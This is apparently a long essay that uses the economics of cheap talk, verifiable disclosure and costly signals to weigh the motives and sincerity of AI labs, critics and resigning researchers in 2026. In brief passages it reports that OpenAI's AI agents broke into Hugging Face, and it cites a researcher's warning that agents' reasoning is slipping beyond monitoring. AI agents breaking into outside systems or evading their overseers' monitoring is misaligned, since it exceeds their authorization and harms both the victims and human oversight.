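The clever arguer may leave things out, but he never lies. Economists have also studied speakers who can say anything they like at no cost, which they call cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can carry information if the speaker and the listener want similar things, and that it carries less as their interests diverge. In their model the speaker knows the truth, both sides know how their interests differ, and the listener draws the right conclusions from what he hears. (Kono and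 Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

This story about a flood wall uses the mathematics of an example in Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT. An engineer knows how high the next flood will reach on a scale from 0 to 1. The town council knows only that every height is equally likely, and it wants a wall exactly as high as the flood. The engineer's firm will build the wall, so he wants it 0.1 higher than the flood, and the council knows this.

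If the council believed exact figures, the engineer would always add 0.1. The council would learn to subtract it, and he would start adding more. But the council can trust a rougher answer, in which he says only whether the flood will be above or below 0.3. It then builds a wall to the middle of the range he names, either 0.15 or 0.65. If the flood will reach 0.2, the engineer would like a wall of 0.3, and since 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65, he truthfully says "below". He would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "above" would get him a wall much higher than he wants.

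If the engineer wanted only an extra 0.01, he could credibly give up to seven different answers. If he wanted an extra 0.25 or more, the council could learn nothing from what he said.

Many interested parties are less credible than the engineer because they want the same thing whatever the truth is. A fundraiser who wants a donation will use any words that reliably bring one in, so donors soon can't learn anything from those words.

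An interested party can still be believable about which of two options is better if it gains equally from both. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better, and his advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a charity that raises money equally well for pandemics and for AI could be believable about which is the greater danger, even if its word that both are serious is worth nothing. But Wolitzky notes that this credibility is fragile, because even a slight preference for selling one product could determine what the seller says.

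Cheap talk can also fail because nobody listens. If the council ignores the engineer, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if he doesn't, the council is right to ignore him. Likewise, a public that dismisses everyone with something to gain gives them no reason to be informative.

### Facts that people can hide but not fake

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied speakers who can keep quiet but can't get away with a lie, because the listener can verify their claims. A skeptical listener who knows what to ask about and what the speaker wants may be able to learn the truth from a single interested party.

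Suppose every used car has an inspection certificate with a score from 1 to 10, which the seller can hide but can't forge. Sellers with a 10 will show it. Buyers then know that a hidden score is 9 at best, so sellers with a 9 show theirs to keep buyers from assuming it's lower, and so on down the scale. A buyer who assumes that a hidden score is a 1 will hardly ever be wrong.

This fails if the buyer has never heard of the certificate. Competition can help him, because a rival dealer has a reason to mention it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to protect a naive or poorly informed listener, but that it can reduce or even remove the listener's need for skill and knowledge if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed.

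Someone who says that alarming test results exist but won't publish them is like a seller who keeps a certificate hidden, and so is a company that says its private tests were reassuring. The listener should suspect that the results are weaker than the speaker implies, but much less so if the speaker has another reason for secrecy. For example, someone who has found out how an AI system could help make a biological weapon should keep the details private, even if publishing them would win the argument.

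None of this works for claims that nobody can check. A listener can't assume the worst when a certificate is missing if anyone can print a perfect one. A rival's denial is also no more reliable than the original claim.

Most real cases fall between lying that does the speaker no harm and lying that is impossible, as Kartik observes in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, models one such case, where two speakers know the truth, want opposite decisions, and suffer more for bigger lies. If lying did them no harm, the listener would learn nothing, and if they could not lie, he would learn everything. When lying is possible but harms them, each speaker sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the listener learns part of what they know.

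If the two speakers are equally matched, Vaccari's listener does best to side with whoever makes the more extreme claim, because large exaggerations carry large penalties. This would be bad advice in a debate about the distant future, because someone who says that AI will end the world in 20 years, or cure every disease, faces little penalty today for exaggerating.

Speakers with opposing interests can still be useful when they face no penalty for lying. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) model two experts who have the same information and advise a decision maker one after the other. If the experts lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps unless both are extremists, in which case neither reveals anything. The published version (2001) adds that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal may bring out the whole truth.

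If both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision maker does no better by listening to both than by listening only to the less biased one, even though the other knows just as much.

### Ten warners

Suppose a warning from one person has a likelihood ratio of 2. If ten such people reach their views independently, the ratios multiply to 1,024, which raises a listener's estimate from 1% to 91%. But if nine of them are repeating what the tenth said, the group's ratio is still 2, and the estimate should rise only to 2%. The 1,580 AI researchers in the survey that Alexander cites have presumably read many of the same papers, so they count for far fewer than 1,580 separate witnesses.

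A shared incentive can weaken the evidence from experts' agreement as much as a shared source can, even if the incentive probably isn't operating. Suppose each of ten experts, judging independently, would warn 80% of the time if there were a danger and 40% of the time if there weren't. There is also a 10% chance that a wealthy donor has secretly paid all ten to warn regardless. A warning from one of these experts is about 1.8 times as likely if there is a danger as if there isn't. Warnings from all ten are still only about twice as likely.

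The other nine add so little because ten independent experts would all warn about a harmless technology only about once in 10,000 times. A 10% chance of a bribe is much larger than that, so if all ten warn and the technology is harmless, the donor almost certainly paid them.

If eight of the ten experts warn and two don't, there was no bribe, because a bribe would have made all ten warn. The likelihood ratio is then about 28, and a listener who started at 1% should rise to 22%. The group is far more convincing with two dissenters than it would be if everyone agreed. The same reasoning applies to ten experts who all say that AI is safe.

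Social pressure can have a similar effect without a donor. Davis points out that if one person reports selectively, listeners can notice that her reports differ from everyone else's. They can't do this if a whole community filters its evidence the same way, even if its members are honest and doing their best.

Davis imagines a city that punishes anyone who mentions more than one fact favoring the other party for every three that favor its own. On some issue, each side has three facts in its favor. An honest resident can safely mention only one of the unwelcome facts, but different residents can choose different ones. A visitor who counts opinions will find almost everyone on the same side. If he instead asks each person for one fact that their neighbors would rather not hear, he can learn all three unwelcome facts.

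## What those who warn and those who reassure stand to gain

To judge how much to discount an interested party's claims, a listener has to know what the speaker gains and which answer brings that gain. Critics of AI warnings have alleged four motives: companies want to advertise how powerful their products are, they want rules their rivals can't afford to follow, they would rather discuss the future than the harm AI does now, and some people warn to win grants, readers or status. Each motive would lead to different conduct, so what companies and campaigners did in 2026 is some evidence of which motives they had.

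### The bomb and the shelter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking to release publicly, and gave selected companies access so that they could fix flaws in their software. Sam Altman of OpenAI dismissed his rival's message as "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells a bomb shelter for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He also granted that some of the safety concerns were real.

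Altman was an odd person to make this complaint. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recounts that he had been warning about extinction since 2015, and critics had accused companies like his of the same trick. In 2023, the computational linguist Emily Bender said in The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* that extinction talk makes a product seem "so powerful it might eliminate humanity".

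If warnings are advertising, they should bring in money, and companies should drop them when they put buyers off. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. But Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported that only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and that the warnings worked much better on investors than on consumers. Companies kept warning anyway, so either they cared more about investors or the warnings weren't advertising.

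Anthropic and OpenAI both sharpened their warnings in June 2026, the month they announced that they had filed for IPOs, their first sales of shares to the public. In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, the AI critic Gary Marcus called their talk of slowing down "pre-IPO marketing". The timing is less suspicious than it looks, because companies this expensive to run are nearly always raising money, so almost any warning will come shortly before somebody buys shares.

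Anthropic's listing on November 19 provided a better test, because a company that warned only to sell its shares would have less reason to keep warning after selling them. Eleven days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which asked Congress for binding limits on companies like his own. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% that day, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, so anyone who still held shares gained. But the rise is weak evidence of a motive, because the stock was recovering from a slide the week before.

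The content of the warnings is more informative than their timing. Advertising explains the claims about AI's power fairly well, but it is a poor explanation for the admissions about control. A carmaker might boast that its car is dangerously fast, but it would hardly advertise that nobody knows how to make the brakes work. Similarly, telling a bank that a model can find flaws the bank's own experts missed is good salesmanship. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Evan Hubinger said in September that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which is a poor way to sell a model to a bank.

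As for Altman's shelter, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic was giving its partners $100 million in credits to use Mythos. Free credits also win customers, but outsiders can test how well a model hacks without knowing why its maker gave away access.

### Rules that rivals can't afford

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments.

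Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists Amodei's proposals, which include mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside the labs, independent tests, and government power to block unsafe models. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and perhaps wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

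The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would exempt its smallest rivals. It applies only to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and only if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The exemption is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wants to shut out its rivals, because rules with that aim should cost them more than they cost Anthropic.

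Sacks has a stronger case about companies just above the line. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. That is 10% of AI revenue for a company that earns $500 million from AI and 0.1% for one that earns $50 billion, so the rules could protect the leaders from a medium-sized challenger. Congress can weaken this effect by drawing the line higher. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would require licensed outside verifiers only for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* in the newsletter amuseonx.

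Sacks also suspected that the labs wanted a regulator's approval to replace product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product harms them. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes the September post in which he wrote this. Immunity from lawsuits would be valuable to the labs, but Anthropic proposed in its June framework that obeying federal rules should not protect a company from being sued. Amodei took the same position in November, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and added that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

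Other parts of the proposals do favor Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so its competitors would have to change more than it would. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten export controls on technology such as Nvidia's AI chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The June framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, order a company to restrict a model it has already released. A company that runs its models on its own servers can obey such an order, but the developer of an open-weight model can't restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

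AI labs could profit from an agreement to slow down even if AI were harmless. New models are very expensive to train, and a lab that stops alone may lose customers, so all the labs might be richer if the law made them stop together. Sacks calls this a cartel, as does The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. GZERO Media adds that the companies are having trouble financing and building data centers, which makes a slower race convenient. But a compulsory pause would most hurt the company with the best new model, and it would give its competitors time to catch up.

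Self-interest could also enter through the choice of evaluators. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an evaluator. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators, and expects that those who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff will end up applying for jobs there. The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Conrad Stosz, who once led the federal agency that tests AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were picking their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from that agency (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times). Anthropic's own framework is stricter than this practice, since it would make evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and suggests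 that agencies could rate them and assign those with good ratings at random.

### What the lobbyists asked for

A company commits itself to very little by calling for regulation in general, but its lobbyists deal with specific bills that might pass. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate panel that government intervention would be critical. Days later he said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI rules were too strict. After a backlash, he said the company had no plans to leave. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The New York legislator Alex Bores says that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

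This record is a reason to doubt both that OpenAI wants strong rules and that it was trying to burden its competitors with regulation, since a company with that plan would have welcomed expensive audits. The record fits better with a wish to look responsible at little cost, or to face one mild federal law instead of many state laws. OpenAI's lobbyists do support parts of the FRONTIER Act, which would override some state laws. But a critic who treats support for any bill as capture and opposition as hypocrisy will find every company guilty, so judging a company's motives requires looking at the details of each bill.

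Anthropic has taken a different position on state laws. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, says he publicly fought a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without passing a federal law to replace them.

The heads of the labs also want different regulators. In the summer of 2026 Amodei called for a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, with reviews that would be voluntary at first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which compares their plans, notes that any complex certification process would be harder for start-ups than for the big labs. Regulatory capture is a more obvious danger in Hassabis's plan, since the companies would fund the body that reviews them. Amodei's agency could hurt Anthropic badly if people hostile to the company controlled it.

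### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained why sincere and selfish people so often support the same rule. Yandle had joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and he expected businesses to welcome his efforts to get rid of expensive ones. Some were afraid he would succeed, because a costly rule can protect a company from competitors, new technology or falling profits.

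His example is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because anyone who wants to buy a drink on Sunday then has to buy from them.

Anyone who wants to know whether Sunday drinking does harm should look at drunkenness and accidents, because the bootleggers' support for the law is no evidence either way. But their support is a good reason to read the law closely, since a law that shuts the bars and leaves the bootleggers alone may not reduce drinking much.

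One person can also belong to both of Yandle's groups. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, and also that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. That benefit doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, but even if he is sincere, that isn't a reason to let him write the rules.

Other people who warn of catastrophe want laws that the labs would hate. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, while Amodei considers even a pause undesirable. Both sides support rules on audits and evaluators, so those are the rules to check for provisions shaped by people who would profit from them.

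### Harm that AI does now

In the Atlantic article, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, called the AI apocalypse a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention. She argued again in June 2026 that the real danger is already here, in lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press in September that AI systems in military technology are already killing people, and that talk of existential risk pushes such issues aside.

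Amodei's September essay discussed his industry's recent failures, which a company that wanted to distract the public would keep quiet about. One of his two main reasons for slowing down was an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. GZERO Media notes that Anthropic had also disclosed that its AI was used by Iran to attack American ships and by China to surveil the Uyghurs.

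Whittaker and Shoker's better argument is about what the proposed rules leave out. The duties in Anthropic's framework concern biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research that could make those dangers worse. They don't cover biased hiring software or police surveillance, though states could still pass laws about both. Legislators have limited time, so a law about catastrophe might delay a law about surveillance even if nobody intended it. That delay would be a drawback of the warnings whether they were true or false.

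### Grants, readers and status

Sacks blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Dylan Evans and Bram Cohen made a similar accusation against small institutes that live on donations. A charity that exists to prevent AI catastrophe would lose its purpose if everyone decided that AI was safe, so it has a reason to publicize alarming results more eagerly than comforting ones. Listeners should therefore treat its reports as filtered evidence.

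Money is a poor explanation for why someone who could work at an AI lab would campaign against the labs instead, since the job would make them richer. Karpf keeps seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000 a year, and says its competitors attract top engineers with eight- or nine-figure salaries. Status is harder to rule out as a motive. Jacob Coxon became famous by resigning, and the former technology executive Steve Dowling suspects that the company heads' warnings are partly about engaging an audience and "probably a little part ego".

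Evaluators have conflicting incentives. A law requiring companies to hire evaluators would bring them work, which gives them a reason to find danger. But an evaluator whose client can switch to another firm next year also has a reason not to find too much. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, which removes the second incentive but leaves it dependent on donors who worry about AI.

Campaigners and companies don't always want the same thing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an AI safety advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's demand for action. He and Amodei both gain if people take the danger seriously, but they disagree about what to do about it. That makes their agreement that the danger exists slightly more convincing than agreement between two companies that want the same law.

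### What a warning costs the company that gives it

Frightened voters can seriously harm an AI company. Communities blocked or delayed 48 data center projects worth over $150 billion in 2025, though people also have other complaints about data centers. Several AI company heads told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI by 2028. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with AI leaders and increasingly saw them as a political liability.

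Warnings could also hurt a company in court. Amodei accepts that AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. A company that has publicly warned that its models might escape control will find it hard to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

Amodei said in November that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay he called very substantial given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models. Sacks is unimpressed because he thinks customers punish unpredictable models and that trading some power for reliability is "simply good business", which would make Anthropic's delay partly an investment. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who wants much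 stricter rules than Amodei does, answers that it sometimes has and sometimes hasn't.

If a company gains when investors are alarmed but loses when voters are, it has mixed incentives to raise the alarm. Listeners who treat its warnings as pure salesmanship overlook the harm it risks among voters, and those who treat them as admissions against its own interest overlook the benefit it gets from investors.

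### Those who say AI is safe

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on. Huang took a phone call from President Trump onstage at a conference, agreed with him that there had been too much alarmism about AI, and said companies could choose their own pace. A slowdown would probably reduce demand for chips, and the export bills that Amodei supports could cost Nvidia sales abroad. Huang therefore has a strong reason to play down the danger whether or not it is real.

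Investors have an interest too. Sacks presents himself as a defender of start-ups, which are where venture capitalists like him make their money. When Sacks attacked Anthropic in 2025, the investor Reid Hoffman defended it as "one of the good guys". Fortune (2025) reported that Hoffman's firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic.

LeCun spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist while Meta was publishing the weights of its models, and strict rules on powerful models could have made that harder. Altman had an even more obvious reason to call the Mythos announcement marketing, since customers who believed Anthropic might have left OpenAI for it. By September he supported Amodei's call to slow down. The Hugging Face incident may have changed his mind, or his company's interests may have changed.

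Politicians want growth, and AI has been a major driver of recent growth in the United States. Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States can't pause because China won't. Bessent may be right, but his argument is about the consequences of pausing, and it would be just as strong or weak even if AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone.

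Opponents of regulation have their own Baptists, who sincerely believe in open research or fear a world in which China's government controls the best AI. *Bootleggers & Baptists*, a 2018 review of Yandle's theory by an economist with experience in several administrations, finds alliances between such believers and bootleggers who profit everywhere, but finds that the winning moral arguments can differ greatly between administrations. Under Trump, the need to beat China has been a winning argument, and it also serves the interests of chip makers and investors well.

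Trump and Sacks distrust the labs for incompatible reasons. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Sacks thinks the rules would make the same companies richer. The companies deserve less belief if Sacks is right, but more if Trump is right about the cost, because they would then be speaking against their own interest.

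### Taking back an update

A listener who stops trusting a warning should move back towards his earlier estimate. Suppose he thought an AI catastrophe was 5% likely, then raised his estimate to 14% because he gave Amodei's warning a likelihood ratio of 3. If he cuts that ratio to 1.2 after learning how much Anthropic might gain, his estimate should fall to 6%, and nothing about Anthropic's profits could take it below 5%.

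A second listener also starts at 5%, but drops to 2% because Huang sounds relaxed. If he discounts Huang as heavily as the first listener discounted Amodei, he should go back up to 4%. Discounting the speaker makes the first listener less worried and the second more worried, though neither has learned anything about AI.

The pursuit of profit can affect the danger itself through what a company builds. An AI company rushing to beat its rivals may skip tests that would have caught a fault, whereas a mechanic's commission on brake repairs doesn't wear out anyone's brakes. Amodei and Karpf disagree about whether Anthropic should help write the rules, but both say commercial competition makes the risks worse.

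## Whether the people who warn believe what they say

A mechanic who earns money from new brakes may tell a driver that the old ones are worn. He may be lying, having measured them and found them sound. He may not have checked. He may sincerely see wear that isn't there, because years of selling brakes have taught him to find it. Or he may have measured them carefully and be right.

People who warn about AI may be lying, may not care whether the warning is true, may sincerely hold a belief that their interests have shaped, or may have good grounds. If listeners knew how often these people's warnings were wrong, they wouldn't need to know why. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so listeners look for clues in how the speaker behaves.

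A liar tells close colleagues something different from what he tells the public. Someone who doesn't care about the truth changes his claim to suit the audience and doesn't let it affect his own plans. A sincere person says the same thing in private, may have said it before he could make money from it, and will sometimes give something up for it. A sincere person misled by his interests behaves the same way, so the only way to tell him from someone with good reasons is to examine their reasons.

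Whether a speaker is lying or merely biased still matters, because it affects what else to believe. A researcher who lies about the danger may also have made up his test results. A researcher who is only biased probably has real results, though he may read too much into them.

### What they said before they had companies

In an October 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues against the "corporate plot" theory, mainly by trying to show that the people giving the warnings aren't lying. He says that experts with no company to promote are as worried as those with one, that the heads of the labs gave the same warnings before they had labs, and that the plot would be "incredibly dumb".

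Besides the survey of AI researchers, Alexander cites independent experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton quit Google to warn the public, and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Bengio turned to activism the same year. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had only just left Google. LeCun, by contrast, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried about a catastrophe.

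These cases show that people without a financial stake in AI can fear it, but not that the company heads do, since they could repeat the same warnings for gain without believing them. As evidence that the company heads are sincere, Alexander relies on what they said years ago.

The evidence of sincerity is strongest for Dario Amodei. On October 27, 2013, he debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worried about AI, in a discussion whose written record fills 62 pages. OpenAI didn't exist yet, and Amodei had no job in the technology industry. Anthropic was founded eight years later, so his concern is unlikely to have begun as marketing for it. The debate shows that he took the danger seriously then, though not that he gave the same odds he gives now.

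In July 2017 Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which AI companies let safety slide, and hoped to get them to cooperate. That statement is weaker evidence, because by then OpenAI was paying him to work on safety. What happened inside the company is more revealing. Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to avert the arms race. As Hedley later told the New Yorker, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. If talk of catastrophe was a sales technique, Brockman hadn't noticed. (Hedley was on Amodei's side of that argument, and this is his recollection.)

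When Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, he had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, though he said he did it to keep an eye on the technology. Alexander's statement that Musk had no business ventures in AI at the time isn't quite right. Musk later agreed to give $10 million to AI safety work. Few people would spend that much to support a warning they didn't believe, but it was a small sum for Musk.

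Sam Altman's statement is the least convincing of the three. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He started OpenAI ten months later and may already have had it in mind. He also wanted regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", a view that suited someone about to start an AI company. That June he said that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Some people take this as a joke, and Alexander thinks it was Altman's one moment of complete honesty. Altman may also have said it without much caring whether it was true.

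Old statements only show what people believed when they made them. Any of the three could have stopped believing in the danger but kept warning about it because it was useful. But a critic who thinks this happened needs some sign of the change, such as an email or a former colleague's account, because the profits alone don't show it.

OpenAI's delayed share sale gives some support to Alexander's claim that the plot would be a bad plan. Soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Altman said that going public in 2026 would be inadvisable, and gave safety concerns as the main reason. According to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), analysts had expected the sale to value OpenAI at over a trillion dollars and raise at least $60 billion. A company that talked about extinction to sell shares would be unlikely to give it as a reason for not selling them. However, Globes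 allows that OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway, and citing safety would make the company look good even if the delay had other causes. Anthropic, meanwhile, went on preparing its own share sale. Companies also often carry out bad plans, so this is the weakest of Alexander's arguments.

### Two months before the shares vested

Actions are usually better evidence of belief than words. A costly signal is an act that most people would find too expensive unless they believed what it expresses. Suppose AI labs employ 1,000 researchers who fear AI and 1,000 who don't but would enjoy being famous for saying they do. If resigning with a public warning costs nothing, perhaps 100 of the first group and 50 of the second will resign, so about two-thirds of the warnings are sincere. If it costs $2 million, perhaps 40 of the first group and two of the second will resign, so about 95% are sincere.

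When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Because he accepted that risk, his refusal suggests that he believes his warnings, whether or not he ended up losing the money. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google is weaker evidence of sincerity, because he was 75 and could have retired without giving up much.

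*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars by leaving. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) gives no figure, but explains that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. A person who wanted only attention could have waited two more months and collected some shares before resigning. Coxon also kept his equity in OpenAI, the other company he accused, so his post put some of his own money at risk.

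Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, took a different risk when he conceded in his reply to Coxon that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Few heads of research say that about their own department in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Coxon had also claimed executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and express more fear in private. If the warnings were a marketing campaign, they would express more fear in public. But the claim rests on Coxon's word about private conversations, and Hubinger's post confirms it for only one senior researcher.

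Critics also ask why Hubinger doesn't quit if he believes what he says. Zeteo calls his decision to keep building AI "capitalist nihilism". The computer scientist David Krueger, who wants governments to cut off the supply of AI chips, told Canadian MPs that people in the industry think somebody else will build it if they don't, according to openparliament.ca. Someone who thinks this can believe AI is dangerous and still work on it. Krueger also said that many want to get rich and a few would welcome AI replacing humanity. He rejected the claim that the warnings are a publicity stunt, but conceded that company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

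### Who arranged the interviews

David Sacks doubted Coxon almost at once and suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. *Follow the Power*, a newsletter essay by Amuse on X that sides with Sacks, gives the most detailed version of this case. The Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, so someone had briefed the paper in advance. Three AI policy advocates, including Kokotajlo, shared the thread within 15 minutes, although the account had almost no history. Five days earlier, two members of Congress had announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

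Amuse on X also looks at the advocates' funding. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. In 2025, a fund associated with him recommended over $2 million for Kokotajlo's organization and $516,000 for the organization of another of the three advocates. No document shows that Tallinn directed anyone to post.

Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarizes better evidence of coordination, reported by the news site Pirate Wires. Citing an email and two people familiar with the matter, Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm that has worked for Yudkowsky and other well-known AI safety figures tried to book Coxon for an interview the day after he resigned. When a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he answered "Not at all". Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded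 to Pirate Wires' questions.

If the report is accurate, that answer was misleading, and listeners should be more careful with anything that depends on Coxon's word alone, including his account of what executives say in private. But the publicity is poor evidence that he doesn't believe the warning. A person who thinks everyone might die would want as many people as possible to hear about it, and would have good reason to accept professional help. The timing is poor evidence too. If he gave up his shares so that the warning would come out while Congress was considering a bill, he behaved like an activist, and activists usually believe in their cause.

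Publicity and a later career in advocacy can offset some of what a person loses by resigning. An organization like Kokotajlo's pays salaries, and fame is worth something even to Coxon, who says he is leaving the industry. But neither of them could count on these rewards. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had given the same warning at least four times since 2023 without anything like this response. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* similarly argues that if a campaign could buy 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image.

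The sceptics' best point is that Coxon revealed no hidden wrongdoing. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said "No, not yet", and he told Mills much the same. He was forecasting what competition would do to the labs. His resignation shows that he took the forecast seriously enough to lose money over it, but it did little to help the public check whether the forecast was right.

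### A security guard and a badge

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. If people lose their jobs for raising concerns, that is evidence that they believe what they say. But OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why the three were dismissed.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. By his account, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody put it in writing. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni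 says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking anything.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had disclosed and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not publish the details and, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes, gave no more specific cause.

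An outsider can't tell from this who is right. A company has good reasons to protect confidential information, but "mishandling information" would also be a convenient charge against a troublesome employee. Either account is consistent with OpenAI's dismissal of two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, one of them from the team working on the control of superintelligence (Silicon, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*).

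The dismissals are also weaker evidence of what the three researchers believe than Kokotajlo's refusal is of what he believes. A loss is evidence of belief only if the person expected it, and Korbak thought that talking to METR was his job. The dismissals are more informative about the employees who remain. Wang took them to mean that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups could be dismissed next. Employees who believe this will keep quiet whether or not it is true, so their silence is weak evidence that they think all is well.

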